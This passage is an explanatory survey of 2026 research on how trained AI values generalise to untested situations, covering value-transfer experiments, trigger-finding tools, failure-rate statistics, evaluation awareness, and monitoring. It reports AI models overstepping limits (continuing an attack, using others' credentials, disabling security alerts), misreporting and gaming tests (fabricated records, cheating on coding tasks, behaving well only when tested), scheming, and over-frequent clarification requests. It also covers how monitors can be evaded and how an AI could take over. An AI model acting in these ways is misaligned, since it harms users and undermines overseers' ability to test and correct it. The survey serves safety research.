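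The value in the third constitution was loyalty to America. Its reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust in American AI. This is a weak reason not to help someone make a weapon, and an implausible one for a model that has read what people usually say on the subject. Li and colleagues explained the purpose of each rule, which is closer to what people usually mean by a reason. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that any reason will do, but weaker evidence against the idea that good reasons help.

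Reinforcement learning can make a value hold in more situations without explicitly teaching the reasons for it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations, and rewarded truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and similar traits. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on 3. Across all 53, it scored 9 percentage points higher on average.

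In the most telling version, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The rewards depended only on the answers, so the model must have either worked out the reasons for itself or not needed them.

Ethical reasoning may have helped in Anthropic's examples by giving the model an occasion to apply a value it already had. A model that has practised asking whom an act would harm will write that question into its own context, and the answer can then influence its next step. In the terms used for the ticket example, this would widen the value's trigger. The advice examples would work the same way, by giving the model practice in noticing what is at stake, and the rewriting step made that noticing more thorough.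 Alternatively, the rewritten answers may just have been better in several ways, including their style and their fit with the rest of Claude's character.

The present experiments can't separate these explanations. A future experiment could train one model on answers that raise the right question but give a poor reason, and another on answers that give a good reason in passing, then compare the two. An odd result from Kutasov and colleagues offers a clue. They put an instruction to stop at nothing before examples in which the model still behaved well, and training on these reduced misconduct more than training on the same examples without the instruction. The reasons in the answers were the same, but the instruction added pressure, and the model learned to behave well despite it.

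### Broadening the training set

If variety in training matters as much as explanation, developers need to know what to vary. Seth Herd discusses this in *Broadening the training set for alignment*. He objects to calling a situation simply in or out of distribution, because situations differ from the training data by degrees. His example is a network that learns to recognise forks. A familiar fork in new light is still within the range of the training examples, while a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far outside it.

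Some less obvious cases fall between these. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork has examples on either side but none close to it. A six-tined fork is familiar except for its number of tines, the feature that matters, which is outside the range the network has seen. Herd thinks most safety tests stay close to the training examples, whereas training a chatbot and hoping its values will hold when it runs large parts of the world means relying on those values in situations far from any it was trained on.

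Herd proposes two ways to widen the range of situations that training covers. Developers can add new kinds of decision, such as whether an AI should copy itself out of its developer's control when a user argues that this would avert a disaster. They can also vary circumstances that should make no difference to the AI's decision, like the length or subject of a task. Engineers have similarly trained drones in simulated rooms with randomly coloured walls so that they would fly in real ones.

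Kutasov and colleagues tested a small change of the second kind. They took ordinary chat training in which users make harmful requests and added descriptions of tools, along with longer and more varied system prompts. The tools didn't help with the requests, and the model never had to act on its own. Even so, its behavior in the agentic tests improved somewhat faster during training than with the plain version. Perhaps the model had associated the presence of tools with situations that don't call for caution, and the new data broke that association.

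Varied training examples have to include situations where the desired behaviour is inappropriate. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples in which it did. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". If every example shows the behaviour in a situation that calls for it, a model can fit them all by always behaving that way. The team now searches its data for patterns that are harmless in a single example but far too common across the set. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data also helped.

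A model trained only on bookings with a hidden clash might interrupt every user who wants to buy a ticket. The developers would also need to train it on errands where the cheapest fare is fine and the model just buys it.

Herd admits that little research addresses the proposal directly, and sees a danger in it. Suppose developers train a system to reason well and seek power ruthlessly, then train it to conclude, whenever it reflects on its goals, that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A strong reasoner might notice the contradiction and decide that it had been mistaken about itself. Real training is less extreme, but it rewards solving problems and pleasing users alongside good conduct. Herd is worried about systems more capable than today's, and nobody has tested whether they would do this.

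Khursheed and colleagues observed a milder conflict when they rewarded their models for breaking rules they had just learned. The models learned to decide that a particular request fell outside the rules, and mostly did not declare the rules void. Some of the character they had been taught survived in tasks unlike those the rewards covered.

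## Predicting which values will carry over

The researchers who rewarded models for breaking their new rules found out what survived by testing the models afterwards. Developers would like to predict this earlier. Before training, they would like to know how teaching a model one value will change its behavior in cases the examples leave out, and before release, which changes in a situation will stop the value from having an effect. Brown and Young could forecast a maze agent's choices from its training history, but in a far simpler setting.

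### One value taught, sixty-six tested

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how teaching a language model one value affects its other values. From a list of 211 principles in Anthropic's constitution, they kept 66 that a model could follow or violate in a single reply. These include pointing out an obvious flaw when everyone else approves, and answering without unrequested moralising.

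They then taught the values one at a time to four open base models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. One method trained the model on pairs of answers, making the answer that better fit the value more likely relative to the other. This method used 4,000 pairs per value, and public datasets had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the 66 values. The other method was ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 generated conversations per value.

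To test the results, the researchers generated 11,188 scenarios in which two of the values recommend different actions. In one, frost is coming and a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a plain yes or no about pruning roses. A language model judged how well each reply served each value. A model's score *a* on a value is its average over the scenarios involving that value, from 0 to 1. If the score is *a* before training on some other value and *a′* afterwards, the transfer score is

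G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

Suppose developers train a model to give honest feedback on creative work. If its score for resisting a crowd's opinion rises from 0.60 to 0.80, G is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so training has closed half the remaining gap. If its score for validating people's emotions falls from 0.60 to 0.45, G is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25, so the model has lost a quarter of what it had. An earlier version of G divided losses by the remaining gap too. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would have counted as −8, and a few such cases would have outweighed the rest. Dividing by the starting score gives −0.42.

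With 49 trained values and 66 tested ones, each combination of model and training method yields a matrix of 3,234 transfer scores. On average, training closed between 26 and 42 per cent of the gap on the value it aimed at. It also changed other values considerably. In one of the eight matrices, the trained value scored 0.33 on average, and the others moved up or down by an average of 0.18. The worst entry was −0.79, which means that training on one value removed almost four fifths of the model's adherence to another from the same constitution. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training on a range of beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic.

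### Representing a value

Filling in such a matrix takes dozens of training runs per model, so Liu and colleagues asked whether a measurement that needs less compute could predict its entries. Each method they compared turns a value into a long list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Values with similar lists are predicted to transfer to each other.

The simplest method feeds the written description of each value to a program that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The second gives the same program replies that follow the value and replies that oppose it, and takes the difference. The other three methods use the model's internals. One takes the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two sets of replies, which researchers call a persona vector. Another estimates the direction in which training on those replies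 would push the activity. The last briefly fine-tunes one copy of the model towards the value and another against it, then subtracts one set of weights from the other.

The researchers used rank correlation to compare each method's similarities with the measured transfer scores. A rank correlation is 1 if the two put all pairs of values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Written descriptions scored 0.05, which is almost useless. Examples of conduct scored much higher with the same sentence program, and the best methods based on internal activity scored 0.45.

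Descriptions of values fail to predict which ones will carry over, and two examples suggest why. One value is to answer established questions without needless hedging, and another is to acknowledge uncertainty instead of stating unsupported claims as fact. The descriptions look similar because both concern confidence, but a model that has practised one may well become worse at the other.

Even a perfect measure of similarity could not reach a correlation of 1 with transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions, while teaching A may help B more than teaching B helps A. Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling by averaging each transfer matrix with its mirror image and correlating the result with the original, which gave 0.89. This figure makes transfer look more symmetrical than it is, because the average includes the original. If the correlation between the two directions is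 *r*, the ceiling is roughly √((1 + r)/2), so a ceiling of 0.89 implies that *r* is only about 0.58. A method that took direction into account could in principle exceed 0.89.

### What a correlation of 0.45 allows

If the predictions and the transfer scores both follow bell curves, a method's correlation determines how often it would correctly pick which of two pairs of values has more transfer. The best method would be right about 65 per cent of the time, a method using written descriptions 52 per cent, and a method at the ceiling 86 per cent.

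Suppose a developer who is about to teach an AI a new value wants to know which existing values it will damage most. If the correlation holds for each trained value separately, the 10% of values predicted to be damaged most would include about 30% of the values that are actually in the worst-damaged tenth. A random 10% would include about 10% of them. To find 80% of them, the developer would have to test almost half the list, starting with those predicted to be damaged most. The predictions can help the developer decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

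Matrices from different models trained by the same method agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.94. A developer could therefore measure transfer on a small model and use the result to predict transfer in a larger one, which would probably work far better than using any of the five representations. However, part of the agreement between models must come from the shared training examples and test scenarios, and the largest model had only 32 billion weights. Correlations between the two training methods were lower, from 0.58 to 0.69, so teaching a model the same value by a different method changes what else it learns.

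### Other values and other situations

One of the 66 values is to prefer reversible outcomes to irreversible ones. A model could score highly on it and still buy a non-refundable ticket while running an errand, because every score in the matrix comes from conversation. Liu and colleagues left out values they could judge only over several turns, with tools, or under a special system prompt. That made the scoring manageable, but it excluded many of the situations where researchers have seen models fail to behave well. Each score also averages over about 340 scenarios, so a rise may come from a small improvement in all of them or a large one in only some.

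Foster's remark is about a single value in two situations, not transfer between values. A matrix for his problem would cover one value at a time, with a row for each situation in which a model learned the value and a column for each situation in which the model was tested for it.

Liu and colleagues did change the situation in one experiment. They trained copies of an 8-billion-weight model on 64 different sets of six values. During the test, they inserted a reply that violated one of the values, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. Copies trained on sets of similar values were more likely to return to their trained behavior, with a correlation of 0.43 when the researchers measured similarity by persona vectors. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict this. The test is a mild version of what happened to Mythos 5, which continued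 an attack it found in its own notes. The results suggest that values which support one another may hold up better after a bad start.

### Forecasting from the training data

Developers often train on a dataset without knowing what values it contains. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone can predict failures from the data alone. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. They scored forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared above one where it did not. When simply asked the questions, the leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5.

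A more elaborate method reached 0.80. One language model reads the dataset for corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly they push towards each failure. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how prone the model already is to it. The result depends almost entirely on the highest rating for any misbehaviour. So the method is mainly good at recognising data that will corrupt a model broadly, and is little help in predicting that a value will hold in chat but fail on errands. The researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to clean a real dataset, the models improved on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

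A high correlation can also have a simple explanation. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used the dataset alone to predict how preference training would change a model's values, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Most of the change was a single shift toward refusing fewer requests.

The team's longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes a prediction that failed. In one dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so training on it seemed likely to make the model safer. Training made the model less safe, because it learned to imitate the preferred answers, and even those were much less safe than what it would have written on its own.

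The effect of a dataset thus depends on the model trained on it. In an extreme case, described in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the change switched repeatedly from one saved copy to the next.

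### Changing the prompt to find the cause

Once a model exists, researchers can look directly for what triggers its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system built at Anthropic that does this by editing prompts. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and a language model picks out behaviour that seems odd. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, each time changing something in the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

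In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 gave the range of a function that produces random numbers as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight. CHIVE traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". A developer might write such a line to encourage good values.

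Karvonen and colleagues used the experiments to test interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal activity into something people can read. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour of the model under study. Claude's AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with any of three tools for reading that model's activity. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and one of them lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

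The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but both were already visible in the transcript. The predictor needed the link between them, and one tool's output stated that link in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools have helped in games where researchers plant a secret quirk in a model, perhaps because a planted quirk stands out, whereas a natural trigger is an ordinary part of the prompt.

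This result matters for the safety claims companies make about their models. Anthropic often uses such tools in its published safety assessments, for example to argue that a model took a forbidden shortcut because it thought the shortcut was legitimate. That argument is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut had it thought it was illegitimate. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims of this kind as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most behaviours in their test were simpler than those in safety assessments, and that the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones.

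### Asking the model about itself

The researchers also used CHIVE's experimental results to train two models to predict whether a given edit to one of their own earlier conversations would have changed their behaviour. Both improved substantially on cases they hadn't seen, including conversations from a different source, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8. They also got better at judging whether a planted hint had swayed them, though their training included no such hints.

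After the models were trained to explain their behaviour in their own words, their explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

A model might predict its own behavior well because it has inside knowledge, or because it has learned its habits from examples, as an outsider could. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, each on data about itself and about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

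*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. The researchers added a separate "observer" role to a model and trained it, partly with CHIVE's method, to answer questions about what the model's usual assistant role had done or would do. On tests such as detecting whether a user's opinion had swayed the assistant's answer, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model reading the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same data scored below 0.7, so the observer's advantage probably came from sharing the assistant's network. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may have to learn its general habits before it can use inside knowledge, which takes more data when the behaviours are varied.

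### Looking for a trigger before a failure

A developer could apply CHIVE's method to the ticket example by measuring how often the model mentions the hospital appointment before it pays. The developer would start from the errand and change one thing at a time, for example by removing the instruction about price, shortening the history of web pages, or having the user ask for advice. If one edit raised the rate of warnings from 10 to 80 per cent, that would suggest which cue had been missing. Such an investigation costs one or two dollars for short conversations, though long errands would cost much more.

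This only works if the developer already suspects that the value fails during errands and has thought of a conflict to hide in one. CHIVE starts by looking for behaviour that seems odd, and a missing warning is easy to overlook because the log shows the model finding the cheapest ticket and buying it. The behaviour must also occur in at least 30 per cent of responses. A lapse that occurs in 1 per cent of responses would be absent from a sample of 30 about three quarters of the time. Some triggers also need several conditions together. Testing ten possible cues one at a time takes ten experiments, but testing every combination takes 1,024.

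Predicting an edit's result without running it would speed up the search, but by less than an AUROC of 0.814 suggests. Given only the transcript, Opus 4.8 correctly predicted 73 per cent of the edits that mattered and 74 per cent of those that didn't. The two kinds were about equally common in that test, but in a real search perhaps one edit in fifty matters. Out of 1,000 edits, the predictor would then flag about 15 of the 20 that matter and about 255 that don't. The developer would run 270 experiments instead of 1,000, but would miss about a quarter of the edits that matter.

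Another approach, used in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), compares a suspect model with a reference model to find prompts that produce unusual internal activity in the suspect model. A language model then guesses the trigger and tests its guess on new prompts with and without the suspected feature. The researchers treat these guesses as leads and check them by hand. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how often a model will misbehave in the conversations its users are likely to have. The estimates were informative about what happened after release, but they don't explain why a model misbehaves.

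With these methods, developers can probably find what triggers a lapse they already suspect, if it happens often and in short conversations. If a lapse happens during long tasks and nobody has thought to test for it, the methods would give them little more than a list of places to look first.

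## Relying on a learned value in an untested situation

A developer who has tested a model where its values seemed most likely to fail, and found no failure, still has to decide whether to release it. After release, users will put the model in situations that nobody tested, where the developer will be relying on those values. Good behaviour in tests justifies that reliance only if the new situations resemble the tested ones in whatever activates the values, and developers often don't know what that is.

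### What a clean record covers

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 test situations and never fails. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

An AI with a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing about 3,000 tests without a failure. After that many clean tests, a statistician would therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives the approximate limit.

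The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in question. Here is a hypothetical example of what happens when they aren't. People use the model a million times a day, and 99 per cent of those uses resemble the tests. The model fails in at most 0.1 per cent of these, or 990 a day. The other 1 per cent of uses are unlike anything in the tests, and the model fails in 20 per cent of them. That makes 2,000 failures a day, more than twice the maximum for the familiar uses.

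Running more tests of the same kind barely helps. After 30,000 clean tests, the familiar uses would account for at most 99 failures a day, but the errands would still account for 2,000. A random sample of real uses would have exposed the problem much sooner. The model's overall failure rate is at least 0.2 per cent, so the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 randomly chosen uses is about 1 in 400. This is a good reason to test models on conversations like those their users have, but a sample of past conversations won't include the new uses people find for a new model.

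Developers also wouldn't know the 20 per cent figure. Without it, they could say only that between 0 and 10,000 errands will go wrong each day. To narrow that range, they would have to test the errands or know enough about how the value generalises to predict the result. They can't test everything. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, and describes evaluations as proxies.

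### Severity, and who picks the situation

Counting failures treats a clumsy answer and a wasted fare as equal. A better measure is the expected harm per day,

H = N · Σₖ qₖ · pₖ · sₖ

where *N* is the number of uses, qₖ is the share of uses that fall in situation *k*, pₖ is the failure rate there, and sₖ is the cost of a failure. If a failure costs £1 in a familiar use and £100 on an errand, the familiar uses cost at most £990 a day and the errands £200,000. Very rare situations can matter most of all. One that arises once a day would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 3,000 uses, yet a single failure there could outweigh everything else if the model were controlling part of a power grid.

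The formula also assumes that the shares qₖ are fixed, but sometimes a person chooses the situation to make the model fail. A model that fails at random in 0.1 per cent of cases has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 attempts. An attacker finds failures faster than random attempts would, and can reuse any prompt that works. A failure rate that is tolerable among ordinary users therefore gives little protection against attackers.

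A model's own plans can also lead it into untested situations. Mythos 5 went to a stranger's software project after the permitted approaches had failed, though nobody at the AI Security Institute had directed it there. A more resourceful agent will find more such routes, and testers are less likely to have thought of them.

### From correctable mistakes to irreversible ones

Judging an AI by its average behavior assumes that people survive each failure and can learn from it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, discussed the case where they might not in a December 2025 talk given in a personal capacity. If an AI misbehaves where little is at stake, its developers can notice and retrain it. But eventually an AI may have its first real chance to do something irreversible, such as seizing power from people. It must not take that chance, or any later one. Its developers can't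 safely test it in that situation beforehand, so they have to infer how it will behave from situations where it had no such chance.

Carlsmith was answering an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that current methods would give a superintelligent AI a tangle of alien drives, and that it would be able to create the world it most wanted, which would be worthless to people. Carlsmith finds the alien drives plausible but thinks the conclusion needs more support. An AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some unfamiliar situations, but not necessarily in the few that matter, and its strange behaviour won't necessarily be a grab for power. For example, an image classifier can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still classify ordinary new photographs fairly well.

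Like Turner, Carlsmith thinks a value can have gaps and still be good enough. Turner argued that the system would avoid its own gaps, while Carlsmith argues that the gaps may be where they do no harm. Someone still has to find out where they are, and Carlsmith sets demanding conditions for that.

Developers have to judge behaviour accurately in the safe situations and reward the right conduct, which becomes harder once an AI does work that people can't evaluate. They have to rule out scheming, in which an AI behaves well under observation to mislead them about what it will do later. They also need a science of generalisation, which they would develop by training AIs in various ways, predicting how each will behave in new but safe situations, and checking the results until the predictions are reliable enough to use in a dangerous situation. The AI also shouldn't become much more capable just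 as it gains the dangerous opportunity. Carlsmith compares the AI to a digital copy of a human brain. People would want to know the copy well before giving it an important job, and they wouldn't give it an intelligence-boosting drug on its first day.

An audience member asked how a science built on AIs that don't scheme could apply to AIs that can. Carlsmith said that it couldn't. A schemer would deliberately corrupt the evidence, so his proposal depends on developers first eliminating scheming by some other method.

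A learned value can also have gaps when the AI isn't scheming, and he is more hopeful about this case. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet they use contraception. They never concealed this tendency, so an experimenter who had offered contraceptives to early humans would have discovered it. Natural selection involved no such tests, but AI developers can run many.

Another questioner suggested that if AIs improve very fast, the gap between the last safe situation and the first dangerous one could be enormous. Carlsmith agreed that this would be more frightening, because a new level of intelligence is especially likely to bring problems that nobody expected. But he doubts that seizing power would be easy. If an attempt had serious downsides and might fail, a slight wish for power might not motivate one, and people might be able to restrict AIs so that the opportunity never arises.

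The objection about search seems harder to answer. An image classifier responds to a picture, but a planner compares many options, and the more it considers, the more likely it is to find one where its values and ours disagree. Carlsmith regards this as a reason for concern. He hopes that safe conduct can consist of refusals, which don't set a target to pursue. An honest person refuses to lie even if one lie would prevent five later ones. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty would refuse to say slightly different things, and might be just as safe to live with.

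However, a planner that wants some distant goal but refuses certain means will look for means just outside the refused category. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, and its refusals rule out 99 of those. If the harmful plans tend to be the quickest, it may well choose the remaining harmful one. Carlsmith accepts that the refusals must cover enough of the nearby cases, but is unsure how hard this is. Turner would presumably be more pessimistic, since he expects learned prohibitions to stay crude.

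### How far the science has got

The science of generalisation is the condition that developers can test most directly, and it was still immature a year after the talk. In the experiments on teaching one value at a time, the best forecast of which other values would change had a correlation of 0.45 with the result. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what goes on inside Claude models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

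Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), however, report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the best fixes their AI agents found also worked in audits lasting several turns and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, devised less effective methods.

These findings are compatible with Lindsey's judgement. The ten failures in the experiment had public benchmarks, so someone had already worked out what each failure looked like and how to measure it. Developers who want a model to care about its users in every task have no such benchmark for the tasks they haven't thought of. Lindsey also says only "often", which allows for successes like the advice examples, which improved Claude's conduct in scenarios that looked quite different.

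### The test as a context

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. If a model's good conduct depends on this recognition, no situation in actual use resembles the tests in the respect that matters. In the illustration, the 990,000 familiar uses would become unfamiliar too, and the 3,000 clean results would put no limit on how often the model fails in actual use.

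This is why Järviniemi and colleagues can't say with any confidence whether the Claude models that came after Mythos 5 have better values. Those models attacked less in the simulated hacking exercises, but they suspected a test more often. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which would ordinarily put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on its rate. If it had suspected a test in two thirds of those runs, only the other 100 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the limit would be 3 per cent. Even that limit holds only if the model writes down its suspicions, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

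Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks someone is checking its ethics has a reason to be careful, but one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may conclude that nobody can get hurt. OpenAI found that models which often engage in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the evaluation itself as well as the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The result surprised OpenAI, which says the models' beliefs about a test's purpose may help explain it. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a test can be useful for ranking models even if it gives the wrong failure rate for each of them.

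Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to ignore bad conduct when a model says that its surroundings are fake, because models also wrongly believe this outside tests. OpenAI has reported that models raise the idea of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. Testers can also cause this false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes exercises in which an outside company told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

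More realistic tests reduce the problem for a while. OpenAI takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them. When a task involves tools, a second model simulates what the tools return. But small inconsistencies in the simulated results can reveal that it is a test, and each generation of models is better at spotting them.

### Why the risk might be low

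Anthropic had to make a judgement of this kind about its own models in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which a model shows only in certain situations. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but claims only that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. The difference makes sense, because testing would quickly reveal a fault that appears everywhere but might never reveal one that appears in 1 per cent of tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

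Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

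The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A deeper investigation might have been more or less favorable.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, its record is weak evidence about its values, and the reassurance may not extend to the next, more capable model. The institute's exercises suggest the same, since some models abandoned attacks mainly because of practical obstacles. Carlsmith wants developers to avoid this situation, in which a model gains a new ability and a new opportunity at the same time.

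### What developers can do in the meantime

The most obvious response is to test more kinds of situation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues built new high-stakes simulations and found four more failures in leading models, including covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. OpenAI gives AI agents a large computing budget to alter tasks and surroundings until a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user.

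Bounding the failure rate at 0.1 per cent for each of 100 kinds of unfamiliar errand takes 300,000 tests without a failure, and a long errand takes much more computation to simulate than a chat. Developers may also be tempted to train on each new failure, which makes the test that found it less informative.

Developers could instead keep the model out of unfamiliar situations, and then they wouldn't need to know its failure rate there. Suppose a filter recognises 90 per cent of the unfamiliar errands and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the familiar uses. Failures on errands would fall from 2,000 a day to 200. But the model would turn away 28,800 requests, of which about 27,000 would have gone well, so users would lose 15 good results for every failure prevented. The filter must also detect the changes that affect the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a dilemma when the AI in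 the story had a name other than Claude, and few filters would treat a change of name as a new situation.

Monitoring means letting the model work in any situation and trying to catch its lapses. It can reveal failures that no tester would have thought of. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts.

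Searching records of past work for rare failures is a huge task. After the incidents in which Claude reached real systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Such a search can support a claim that these incidents are rare, but this one came months too late to prevent the January incident.

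Monitors that block an action before it takes effect are better suited to preventing irreversible harm, though they cause delays and false alarms. They also keep developers from seeing what the model would have done next. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic told US regulators in October 2026 that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning will become less useful if models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey says this has made it more urgent to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

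An easier safeguard is to ask the model, before it acts, whether the action would harm anyone. The institute's replays showed that the answer alone can't be relied on to change the model's behaviour. But a separate program could act on the answer, for example by blocking a payment whenever the model's answer is that it might hurt the user. With 16 corrections in its notes, Mythos 5 continued its attack but usually labelled it harmful, so such a program would have stopped most of those runs.

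With misleading notes and no corrections, it would probably have let the attack through. Asking a fresh copy of the model avoids some of the bias that builds up during a task, but the copy may lack an important detail, like the email about the hospital appointment. And if developers keep training the model with such a program in place and reward it for finishing tasks, the model might learn to give whatever answer lets it continue.

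The remaining safeguard is the model's own reflection, which Turner expected to keep a system away from situations where its values lapse. Reflection needs no filter or list of situations, so in principle it covers cases nobody has imagined, but it is also the hardest safeguard to check. Mythos 5 reasoned about whether its attack was acceptable and often convinced itself that it was. In the institute's replays, models that did not continue the attack typically left in place what had already been done to the maintainer. A system that had truly reconsidered would probably clean up, but this is only weak evidence about the models' reflection, since some of them had few corrections indicating that he was real.

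Carlsmith describes a model that acts as a conscientious objector, which would limit the damage if its reflection went wrong. The model would refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it wouldn't try to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down. A mistaken refusal might still harm the user, for instance if they needed the ticket that night, but the developers could correct the model afterwards.
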